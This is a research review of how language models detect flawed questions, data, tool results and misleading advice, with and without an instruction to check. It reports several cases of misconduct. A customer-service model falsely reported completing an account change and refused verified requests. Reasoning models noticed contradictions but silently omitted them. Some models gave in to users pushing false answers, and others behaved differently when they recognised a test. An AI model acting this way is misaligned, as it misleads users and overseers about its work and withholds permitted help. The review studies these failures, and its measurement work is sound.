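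The prompting gap is 55 points in both the second and third rows. In the second, the instruction changed only the threshold, while in the third, the model became better at telling flawed inputs from sound ones.

The two cases are very different for someone using the model. Suppose 100 of the sales manager's 1,000 tables contain duplicates. Without the instruction, the model flags 20 of them, along with 18 sound tables. With the instruction and a 30% false-alarm rate, it flags 75 of them and 270 sound tables, so more than three quarters of its warnings are false. If the rate is 5%, it flags only 45 sound tables. She might accept even 270 false warnings if missing a duplicate is far worse than checking a sound table.

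If only the threshold moves, the unprompted failures probably occurred because the model was detecting signs of trouble but not reporting most of them. A rise in sensitivity suggests that the instruction made the model do some checking it would otherwise have skipped.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, mostly changed models' threshold for refusing. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Differences in sensitivity, the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and varied in direction from model to model. Clearer instructions made models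 refuse more but did not reliably improve their sensitivity. The three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from older or smaller models.

A test that counts only the errors a model catches can miss a large change in how often it flags correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, told five models to verify an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct, and others broke exactly one of the user's requirements. For each bad recommendation, the models could see a review that revealed the problem. The researchers also varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the assistant claimed. But as the claims became more detailed, the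 share of correct recommendations wrongly flagged rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while it barely changed in two Claude models.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to measure this gap, because models can reach nearly the same accuracy by making opposite mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models deciding when to use a tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it didn't need to.

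Thresholds from different benchmarks aren't comparable either, since $c$ depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. To get a common scale, Dong and colleagues wrote questions about physical situations and scored each proposed action by how much closer it would bring things to normal. A very dry room is two steps from normal, so a humidifier that adds two steps scores +2, while a dehumidifier that removes three scores −3. An action is worth taking if its score is above zero. Of the 21 models whose thresholds the researchers could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to act. Two releases of a Mistral model of the same size had thresholds on opposite sides of zero, so size alone doesn't determine the threshold.

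Some of that reluctance came from a habit of answering "No". The researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, and found that the habit explained most of the reluctance in four of 16 models. On a benchmark that asks "Is there an error? Yes or no", the same habit could look like a high threshold.

These formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound inputs. If it doesn't, a change in threshold alone can look like a small change in sensitivity. Researchers can check this by giving the model instructions of varying urgency and testing whether the resulting hit and false-alarm rates fit a single value of $d'$.

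### Pressure from right and wrong users

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used the same separation to study vigilance, the capacity to assess both a message's source and its content. A vigilant model gives no weight to a claim of expertise that it can't verify, and re-examines the question itself. It should change its answer when a user corrects a real mistake, and keep a correct answer when a user pushes for a false one. A model that never changed its answers would score very well on a test in which users only pushed for false ones.

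The researchers put about 1,860 exam questions to each of seven models and kept those on which a model gave the same answer four times. A scripted user then asked the model to switch to a false answer if it had been right, or to the true one if it had been wrong. The user might simply disagree, claim to be a specialist, cite a textbook or repeat the demand, but never gave an argument. Giving in to a correct user counted as a hit, and giving in to a wrong one as a false alarm. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

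Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, accepted more corrections than any other model, at least 98% under every kind of pressure, but it also abandoned correct answers 96% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro were best at telling valid corrections from wrong ones, with $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a $d'$ below 0.9.

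When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of the seven became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could tell real textbooks from invented ones had an extra clue. Stronger wording had little effect, though the two GPT-6 models gave in to it less often.

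Basta and colleagues then tested an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It told the model to re-check its answer when the user insisted or claimed expertise, but to change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. They ran three models through the same conversations with and without the instruction. The table gives the results when the user claimed expertise.

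| Model | Instruction | Gave in to wrong user | Gave in to right user | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Evidence-gated | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Evidence-gated | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Ordinary | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Evidence-gated | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

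The instruction mostly changed how ready the models were to give in. GPT-6 Luna almost stopped giving in to users who were wrong, but also accepted only about half as many corrections. Its sensitivity did not reliably improve under any kind of pressure, and fell when the user simply disagreed. Ministral 3B didn't benefit.

Llama's apparent gain in the table is hard to interpret because its original rates were too close to 100% for a reliable estimate of $d'$. A one-sentence warning not to simply agree with the user also raised its sensitivity about as much. The conversations with citations give better evidence of improvement. In those, the evidence-gated instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 96% to 70%, while Llama still accepted about 97% of corrections. This gain remained when the instruction was compared with the simple warning.

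These values of $d'$ may partly reflect question difficulty. A planted flaw and its sound original are versions of the same problem, but the questions a model gets right are different from the ones it gets wrong, and the ones it gets wrong may be harder. If a model gives in more easily on hard questions, it will seem to distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, even if it has not assessed what they said.

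Giving in on an answer also didn't predict giving in on an action. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-service agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in 20% it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

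### What the instruction and the grading add

An instruction to check suggests that there may be something to find. If every input in the prompted condition is flawed, a model can do well just by being readier to report flaws. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the effect of a stated expectation by asking models whether texts came from an AI and telling them what share did. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

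How much the model has to work out for itself depends on the wording of the instruction. If told to "check for duplicates", the manager's assistant only has to search. If told to "check the data before you use it", it also has to work out what might be wrong. A large gap with the first wording and a small one with the second would suggest that the assistant can search but doesn't know what to search for.

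The answer options can also increase false alarms. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports that models wrongly flagged 83.6% of neutral texts when they had three options, none of which let them call a text benign. With a fourth option for benign texts, they wrongly flagged 60.2%.

Most studies use another language model as the grader, and its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose a grader wrongly records a warning in 5% of the answers that contain none. For the invented model above, that would lower the measured $d'$ from 1.21 to 0.78 without the instruction, but only from 1.20 to 1.14 with it. The instruction would seem to have improved sensitivity, but only because the grader's errors lower $d'$ more when false alarms are rare.

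Comparing the grader with people helps if the people agree with each other. In the study by Basta and colleagues, three human coders agreed closely on whether a model had given in, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached only 0.47 on whether a model's explanation credited the user with changing its mind. For planted flaws, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the reviewing model rejected a bad restaurant recommendation for the right reason, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would get credit for catching every error. The model named the requirement the restaurant broke in 98% of cases.

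Some flaws, such as a misspelled column heading that doesn't affect the manager's totals, don't deserve a comment. In one type of PCBench problem, a worked solution contains a mistake and the user then asks an unrelated question. A model fails if it answers the new question correctly but ignores the mistake. That may be the right grade for a model used as a tutor, but it is harsh for one used only to calculate. Planting some flaws that change the answer and some that don't would show whether a model reports the ones that matter. *RPCBench* (2026), a later benchmark about requests for recommendations, also compares ways of handling a flaw once the model has found it. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks left this out.

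It's often unclear how well people would do on the same task. A human analyst asked for sales totals might miss the duplicates as often as a model that scores 20%. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline for a related task. Each of 800 people read one piece of AI reasoning about a moral scenario and judged whether it contained an error. They flagged 15.5% of the sound pieces, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. By the formula above, their sensitivity was about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Models given the same task also had more trouble with missing steps than with contradictions. But these people knew they were looking for errors, so the study gives a baseline only for the prompted condition. For the unprompted condition, researchers would have to give people the ordinary task and count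 how many point out the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can understate the gap between ability and use if its flaws look deliberate. When a library's share of German books changes halfway through a paragraph, for example, a model may suspect a trick question and start looking for errors. It would then catch more flaws unprompted in the test than in real work, where a flaw such as duplicated rows in a spreadsheet looks like an accident.

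Models can partly tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues tried nine models from 2025 or earlier on 1,000 transcripts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. But all nine classified transcripts as tests too often. A model's remark that it's being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has recognized a test, unless researchers also know how often it says so in real conversations.

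Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared models' behaviour in tests and in real use in a study for OpenAI, covered in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

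The likely reason is that many of them guessed the test's purpose wrong. When a model recognized that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8%, perhaps because it took the warnings for an attack. The test and real cases were only roughly matched. Still, a planted flaw could cause the same confusion if a model thought the problem tested whether it followed instructions and so worked with the numbers it had.

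In other cases, telling a model that it is being tested does improve its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

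*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they say they are being tested. In one study, saying so had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, while in another it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to correct the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and making a substantive choice on that basis, but gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

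### What an evaluation should report

To separate sensitivity ($d'$) from threshold ($c$), a reader needs to know how often the model flags flawed inputs and how often it flags sound ones, both with and without the instruction. Evaluations should report these four rates alongside $d'$ and $c$, so that readers can recalculate both measures, and should give the exact wording of the instruction.

The number of sound inputs matters as much as the number of flawed ones. In the invented example, a 2% false-alarm rate means two warnings in 100 sound inputs. One warning would have put $d'$ at about 1.5, and four would have put it at 0.9. Real evaluations sometimes have far fewer sound inputs. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested false alarms with 15 correct database queries per model. One version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of them and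 o3-mini flagged none, but with so few queries, no difference between models was statistically significant. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% also makes $z$ infinite. Evaluators usually fix this by adding half a case to the number of flagged inputs and one to the total before dividing, and they should report doing so.

The grader's error rate should be reported for sound inputs as well as flawed ones, because even a small overall error rate can exceed the false-alarm rate the grader is meant to measure. To see whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, it is useful to measure how much its flagging rates change when the same flaw appears in realistic material, such as an old spreadsheet with its other imperfections left in.

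Both conditions also need the same model version, tools and limit on reasoning. Even then, an instruction to check may lead the model to write a longer chain of thought, and it may find the flaw because of the extra reasoning. Reporting the length of the reasoning in each condition lets readers see whether the instruction changed how much the model reasoned or only what it mentioned.

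## Noticing errors in questions and data

Errors inside the question itself, such as contradictions and arithmetic slips, are the easiest to test because a model needs no outside knowledge to catch them. PCBench contains only such errors. One of its problems gives two conflicting percentages for the German books in a library, and a model can pass without refusing to answer. In Li and colleagues' example of a good response, the model pointed out the conflict, assumed the later percentage was right and answered that 15 books are in Spanish.

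The benchmark has four kinds of flaw, with 100 problems of each kind at each of three levels: school word problems, questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, and competition mathematics. Some problems, like the library one, contain a direct contradiction. In others, the researchers worked out a consequence of the given facts, changed it and added it to the problem, so a model has to do some arithmetic to find the conflict. The last two kinds contain a faulty solution, and the model has to either continue a half-finished one or answer a new question that follows a complete one.

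Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of flaws that seven of them named.

| Model | Without a request to check | With a request to check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 | 39.7 |
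| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 28.3 |

All 15 models named more than half of the flaws when asked to look for them, but none named more than 41% without being asked. OpenAI's o4-mini had the second-highest rate when asked and the lowest when not asked. A buyer who chose it for its score on an error-detection test would have got the model least likely to mention an error in ordinary use.

Reasoning helped some models and not others. Turning on chain of thought in the three Qwen3 models, where it is optional, raised their unprompted rates by 6 to 11 points and changed their prompted rates by less than 3, so reasoning seems to have made them use more of an ability they already had. But the reasoning models o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse unprompted than every model that answers directly except GPT-4o.

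Detection also varied with the kind of flaw. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out more than 55% of the direct contradictions unprompted, but all the models did badly on half-finished solutions. Detection rates also fell as the mathematics got harder, from about 48% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3, which still had the best result on the hard problems. Part of that drop is probably due to limited ability, since mistakes in competition mathematics are hard to find even when a model is checking for them.

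### Noticing an error and leaving it out

PCBench also records how much each model wrote, in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and produce. On the easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 956 tokens for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one. When the prompt included an instruction to check for errors, the average for a flawed problem was 1,014. Without that instruction, R1 probably went over the inconsistent numbers repeatedly, whereas with it, R1 could stop once it had found the error.

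Seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less about flawed problems when the prompt asked for a check, and all seven models that answer directly wrote more. Length can't show that a model identified the contradiction, because a confused model would also write more. A transcript is better evidence, and Li and colleagues print one from R1.

In that problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half. A skein holds 364 yards, and a planted statement gives Mariah's share as 182 yards, although a quarter of 364 is 91. In its chain of thought, R1 noted that the 182 yards contradicts the quarter and considered possible reasons, including a misprint, a bad translation and a test of whether it could pick the relevant numbers. It then decided that it was probably meant to ignore the fraction. Its final answer was 364 yards, with an explanation that Mariah had used half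 a skein and no mention of the quarter or the contradiction.

Guessing that the question was a test may have discouraged mention of the contradiction, because a model that takes a contradiction for an examiner's distractor has a reason to work around it without comment. Li and colleagues suspect that similar behaviour explains why o3-mini and o4-mini so rarely point out flaws unprompted, but they don't report how often a model noticed a flaw and left it out.

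### Questions about pictures

*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for models that process images as well as text. Its benchmark, ISEval, consists of mathematics questions about pictures. GPT-4o rewrote each question to contain one of seven kinds of error, and human annotators removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 300 of each kind. In one example, the question states that there are only four rings, but the picture shows eight. Ten models answered every question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request to check the premises for errors.

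GPT-4o reported 4.71% of the errors when it wasn't asked to look for them and 55.14% when it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest unprompted rate, at 21.95%, and rose to 57.72% when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.43% to 39.10%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the smallest gap, from 5.90% to 19.33%, but only because it found few errors either way.

Models were best at catching bad advice in the question, such as a wrong formula. Gemini reported 51% of these errors unprompted and 84% when the prompt asked for a check. It did much worse when two conditions in the question couldn't both hold, reporting 13% unprompted and 28% when asked to check. Asking for a check isn't enough for errors like these, because the model often can't find the conflict.

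Some of the errors in ISEval didn't need to be pointed out. One of the seven kinds is extra information that doesn't affect the answer. GPT-4o never mentioned it in 300 unprompted tries, and a good human tutor might well ignore it too. Another kind is a missing condition, which includes details that the text omits but the picture shows. A model that reads a missing length off the diagram has done what the user wanted. But these two kinds don't explain the gap, because GPT-4o's averages without them would be 5.7% and 59.8%.

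False alarms are a bigger problem. ISEval contains no sound questions, so, like PCBench, it can't show whether the request helps models detect flaws or only makes them more likely to report one. *MMPCBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of flawed questions with images, also scores whether the model found the cause of the problem and offered a useful remedy, so vague complaints score lower.

Telling a model to check for errors can cause many false alarms. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this with questions that rest on false facts. Under an ordinary prompt, the model it tested explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to challenge premises, the model disputed 74% of the false ones, but also 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. These rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.5 by the formula for $d'$ in the previous section.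 Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did even worse, disputing 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

The researchers got better results by using a probe of the model's internal states to decide when to give the instruction. The probe flagged 35% of the questions as suspicious, and the researchers gave the instruction only with those. The model then disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, a sensitivity of about 0.9. When they gave the instruction with a random 35% of the questions instead, the rates were 26% and 20%. The model's internal states apparently held some information about which premises were false, but the model used it poorly when given the general instruction. These questions require knowledge about the world, though, so false alarms may be much rarer for contradictions that a model can find by reading.

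### Newer models

*RPCBench* extends the evidence to models from the first half of 2026. It has 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news articles, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each request comes with data about the user and the available items, which the model can use to check it. In one, the user asks for somewhere to have breakfast on Sunday because a restaurant called First Watch is closed that day, but the data list it as open from 7:00 to 14:30. A model passes if it mentions the problem in its final answer.

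The 11 models tested on RPCBench reported 51.5% of the flaws on average. Two Llama models from 2024 lowered the average, reporting only 19.1% and 22.7%. The other nine, all from 2026, reported between 53.8% and 60.0%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest and GPT-5.5 close behind. These rates are much higher than those in PCBench and ISEval, but the flaws are different, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved. None of RPCBench's prompts ask for a check, so its results also can't show whether the prompting gap has narrowed.

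To measure false alarms as well as detections, researchers gave 11 models 400 flawed requests and a nearly identical sound version of each. The models reported 49.45% of the flaws and wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%. That gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a threshold $c$ of about 1.3, which means the models were quite reluctant to report flaws. These figures are rough because they pool 11 models and ten kinds of flaw, some far more obvious than others. But they do rule out the possibility that the models were criticising requests at random, and if anything they suggest that the models criticised too few.

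Once a model had reported a flaw, it usually handled it well. The judges, three language models, scored how accurately each response located the cause and how sensibly it dealt with it. On scales from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.84 and 0.79. The benchmark combines them with the detection rate in one score:

$$\text{score} = D \cdot \frac{2LS}{L+S},$$

where $D$ is the detection rate, $L$ the score for locating the cause and $S$ the score for handling it. Most models lost far more through $D$ than through the other two. Two human annotators agreed with the judges on 95% of decisions about detection, but on only 71% of the scores for handling, so the detection rates are the firmer part of the result.

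The results vary widely by kind of flaw, which the averages don't show. For seven models, the researchers could also read the chain of thought, so they had the judges look for the flaw both there and in the answer. The third column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Kind of flaw | Reported in the answer (11 models) | Noticed in the reasoning (7 models) | Left out of the answer, of those noticed |
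|---|---|---|---|
| The request lacks necessary information | 10% | 41% | 73% |
| The request contradicts itself or the data | 63% | 93% | 23% |
| The data can't settle the request | 77% | 98% | 12% |
| The request goes beyond what the system can or should do | 67% | 88% | 19% |

Overall, these models left 27% of the flaws they had noticed out of their answers. Omissions like R1's failure to mention the yarn therefore also occur in other transcripts and in later reasoning models. The seven models noticed nearly all the contradictions, and most of their failures on these were failures to report what they had noticed. GPT-5.5 left out the smallest share of what it noticed, 20%, though its chain of thought was available for only about three quarters of the requests.

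The models noticed fewer than half of the flaws that involved missing information and reported few of the ones they noticed, but some of that silence was reasonable. One user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and wants to be sure it can support "my weight and the plates". The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. The benchmark treats the request as flawed because the user hasn't given a weight. A shop assistant would probably recommend the bench with the 600-pound limit, but a model that did so without mentioning the missing weight would fail.

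A few contradictions are equally harmless. Another user asks whether to read a short book on exile and names the wrong publisher, which doesn't affect whether the book suits him. The wrong opening hours are much more serious, since a model that accepts them sends the user somewhere else for no reason. RPCBench weights all these contradictions equally.

Noticing what a user has left out also seems to be partly separate from general ability. *ProactBench* (2026) tests 16 models in conversations where the user leaves something important unsaid. In one of its three kinds of situation, no model succeeded more than 37% of the time, and success was unrelated to scores on six standard tests of reasoning and coding. *ProactBench* attributes this to the models' default behaviour rather than to a limit on their abilities.

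Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead models to report more flaws in RPCBench. RPCBench divided each model's responses into ten equal groups by the length of the chain of thought. Models reported 56% of the flaws in the shortest group, 63% in the seventh and 39% in the longest. Much of the final drop probably reflects which requests set off very long reasoning. After adjustment for the model, the kind of flaw and the length of the input, detection rose with the length of the reasoning and then levelled off, but the longest chains of thought still went with worse handling of the flaws.

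Irrelevant data also lowered the models' scores. For 400 requests, the researchers removed by hand every field unrelated to the flaw and ran all 11 models again. The average combined score rose from 0.53 to 0.67. They could identify the fields to remove only because they already knew where the flaws were. A sales manager who exports a table with forty columns doesn't know which ones to delete, so her results will probably be closer to the lower figure.

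### Errors that turn up during a job

In all of these tests, the flaw is present from the start. An agent may also encounter one partway through a task, in a tool result. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a system for testing this, which runs an agent once, records every tool result, then runs it again with one result changed and everything else the same. Any difference in the agent's behavior then comes from the changed result, apart from random variation in the model's output.

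One study tested four models in five set-ups on 120 new or adapted scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Some faults are visible, such as a tool that takes too long or returns an error message. The agents handled these properly in 184 of 200 runs, for example by reporting the failure rather than making up a result. Other faults come with no error message, such as when a tool returns an out-of-date figure, an empty result or an answer to a different question, or when two tools contradict each other. The agents succeeded in only 95 of 200 runs with these faults.

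In one scenario, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's current population. The altered tool result gives 1.21 billion, dated 2011. Three of the five set-ups reported this as the current population. DeepSeek-V4-Pro warned that the figure came from the 2011 census and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. GPT-4.1 mini gave only the newer figure. Because the user had asked for recent data, the agents had more reason to check the date than in most tasks.

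An empty result is probably the easiest to misread. If an agent searches a company's records for complaints about a product and finds nothing because the database is offline, reporting "no complaints" treats missing data as evidence that nobody complained. In scenarios like this, DeepSeek passed nine times out of ten, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini each passed only once.

An error message shows directly that something went wrong, while a year in a data field reveals a problem only if the model compares it with the task. Mazumder and Lia found a similar difference when they tried to repair the weakest agent, Llama. Software that automatically repeated failed tool calls raised its success with timeouts from three scenarios to ten. It did not help with out-of-date results, because repeating the call returns the same old figure. All their fixes combined raised success with empty results from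 one scenario to seven, but success with out-of-date figures stayed at three.

These numbers are small and not very stable. Llama's results on the same scenarios differed by up to three out of ten between the main experiment and the baseline for the repairs. Mazumder and Lia themselves wrote the scenarios with silent faults, and they present the weakness as a hypothesis. They also didn't test whether a general warning to check tool results would help, so some of the failures may come from a lack of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model in the test, did best on the silent faults but still missed 11 of 40.

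Analysing data is closer to the sales manager's problem. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 57 data-analysis tasks in which the agent has to clean a raw dataset before working out the answer. Most of the models tested, all from 2025, did worse on these tasks than on others. GLM-4.6 succeeded on 22% of the tasks that required complex tool use and only 8% of the data-analysis tasks. In the paper's example task, the agent is told to clean the data, so the results are better evidence of whether models can clean data than of whether they do it unprompted.

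Xi and colleagues also score answers differently from the critique benchmarks, checking only the final number or phrase. An agent that removed the repeated rows from a sales table without saying so would pass, and one that stopped to ask whether they were real sales would fail. PCBench would fail the first agent and pass the second. The manager would want the correct total and a note about the rows, but neither scoring method requires both.

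For code, the closest evidence is the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues described earlier, in which models rated failed repairs lower when instructed to look for bugs.

### False statements in medical records

In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models medical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models had the knowledge to recognise that the requests made no sense, but they complied up to 100% of the time, which meant writing misinformation. Prompts that allowed them to refuse and stressed recalling the facts first improved the results, as did further training.

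In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues put the false statement in the patient's records rather than in the request. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, published by Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, they added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios. Mount Sinai reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while a University of Nebraska Medical Center summary gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

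Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false statements more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. The headline of HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) puts the error rate for the notes at almost half. An invented recommendation in a discharge note is hard to notice because the rest of the note is real and the false line matches its style.

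The comparison with social media is harder to interpret. Common health myths have circulated for years, so models' training data probably includes many rebuttals of them, but it can't include rebuttals of recommendations that the researchers had just made up for the notes. Models might therefore do worse on the notes even if the source of a statement had no effect on them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same false statement in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

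It's also unclear how often the models were looking for errors without being asked. The University of Nebraska Medical Center summary describes their two tasks as detecting misinformation in a recommendation and identifying a logical fallacy, which suggests that at least some prompts asked for a judgment. If so, the failures are more worrying for doctors than a failure to check unprompted, because a reminder to check might not fix them. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models generally identified fallacies better when the prompt made the fallacy explicit than when it was neutral. A model that summarises a discharge note for a busy doctor gets no such hint, and the doctor may not read the original.

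## Noticing misleading advice and self-interested sources

A doctor who can't tell from the wording that a line in a discharge note is false can still ask who wrote it and why. This kind of vigilance concerns the source rather than the message. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts of it, judging whether a source knows what it's talking about and judging whether it has the listener's interests at heart. For the second, people consider what the speaker intends and what the speaker gains from being believed.

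Suppose a consultant emails a sales manager to recommend an accounting package. If he has never used it, she can learn little from his opinion, favorable or not. If he earns a fee on every sale, she can also learn little from his praise, but a warning not to buy would be unusually convincing.

People are fairly good at noticing misleading advice and self-interested sources. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that adults keep track of how accurate their informants have been, and that children start doing so remarkably early. People also find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

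### Sources that know nothing

The experiments on user pressure described earlier included unverified claims of expertise. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) instead told models exactly how reliable a source was. Two reasoning models answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Just before each answer, the prompt described a predictor that was right with a stated probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. The prompt then gave the predictor's choice, for example D.

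If the predictor is right with probability $r$, its choice of D should multiply the odds of D being correct by

$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25% this equals 1, so the prediction carries no information and the model should ignore it. At 0% it equals 0, so the model should rule D out. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%, so their shifts didn't consistently follow the stated number. The reliability was stated right next to the prediction, so the models didn't have to search for a reason to doubt it.

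### Advice with a stated motive

To study motives, Wu and colleagues began with a guessing game from psychology. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. The first player gets easier pictures. The second player guesses, then sees a number from the first player and may revise the guess. The number is either advice, which may be dishonest, or the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied".

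GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, shifted their answers more towards those they saw by spying on another player than towards that player's advice, as people do. They also relied more on the other player when they shared the reward with that player than when they competed for it. But the models were told in the prompt that advice didn't have to be honest, so they didn't need to infer that themselves.

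With chain of thought, the models moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions. People moved 34% of the way when the number came as advice and 37% when they had spied it. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can increase trust in what others say. Moving that far may also have been sensible, since the models' first guesses were wrong more than half the time and the other player had an easier picture.

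A second experiment tested finer judgments. In one scenario, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbour or stranger recommends a credit card and sends a sign-up link, earning a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. In the others, a doctor who may have received drug company payments prescribes a new drug, and an estate agent on commission recommends a house. Each scenario has 16 combinations of speaker and payment, and for each one the language model rated the card, drug or house from 0 to 100.

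To decide how much a listener should discount each speaker, Wu and colleagues used a rational model that Oktar and colleagues had developed for people. It treats a recommendation as something the speaker chose to say. The speaker weighs what an action $a$ is worth to the listener, $R_L(a)$, against what it is worth to the speaker, $R_S(a)$:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a).$$

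Here $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker then tends to choose the statement $u$ that would lead a trusting listener to the best joint result:

$$P_S(u) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi(a \mid u)\Big).$$

The term $\pi(a \mid u)$ is the chance that a listener who takes everything at face value would do $a$ after hearing $u$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the speaker picks the better statement. A vigilant listener considers how likely this speaker would be to recommend the product if it were good and if it were bad, then updates her earlier opinion by Bayes' rule.

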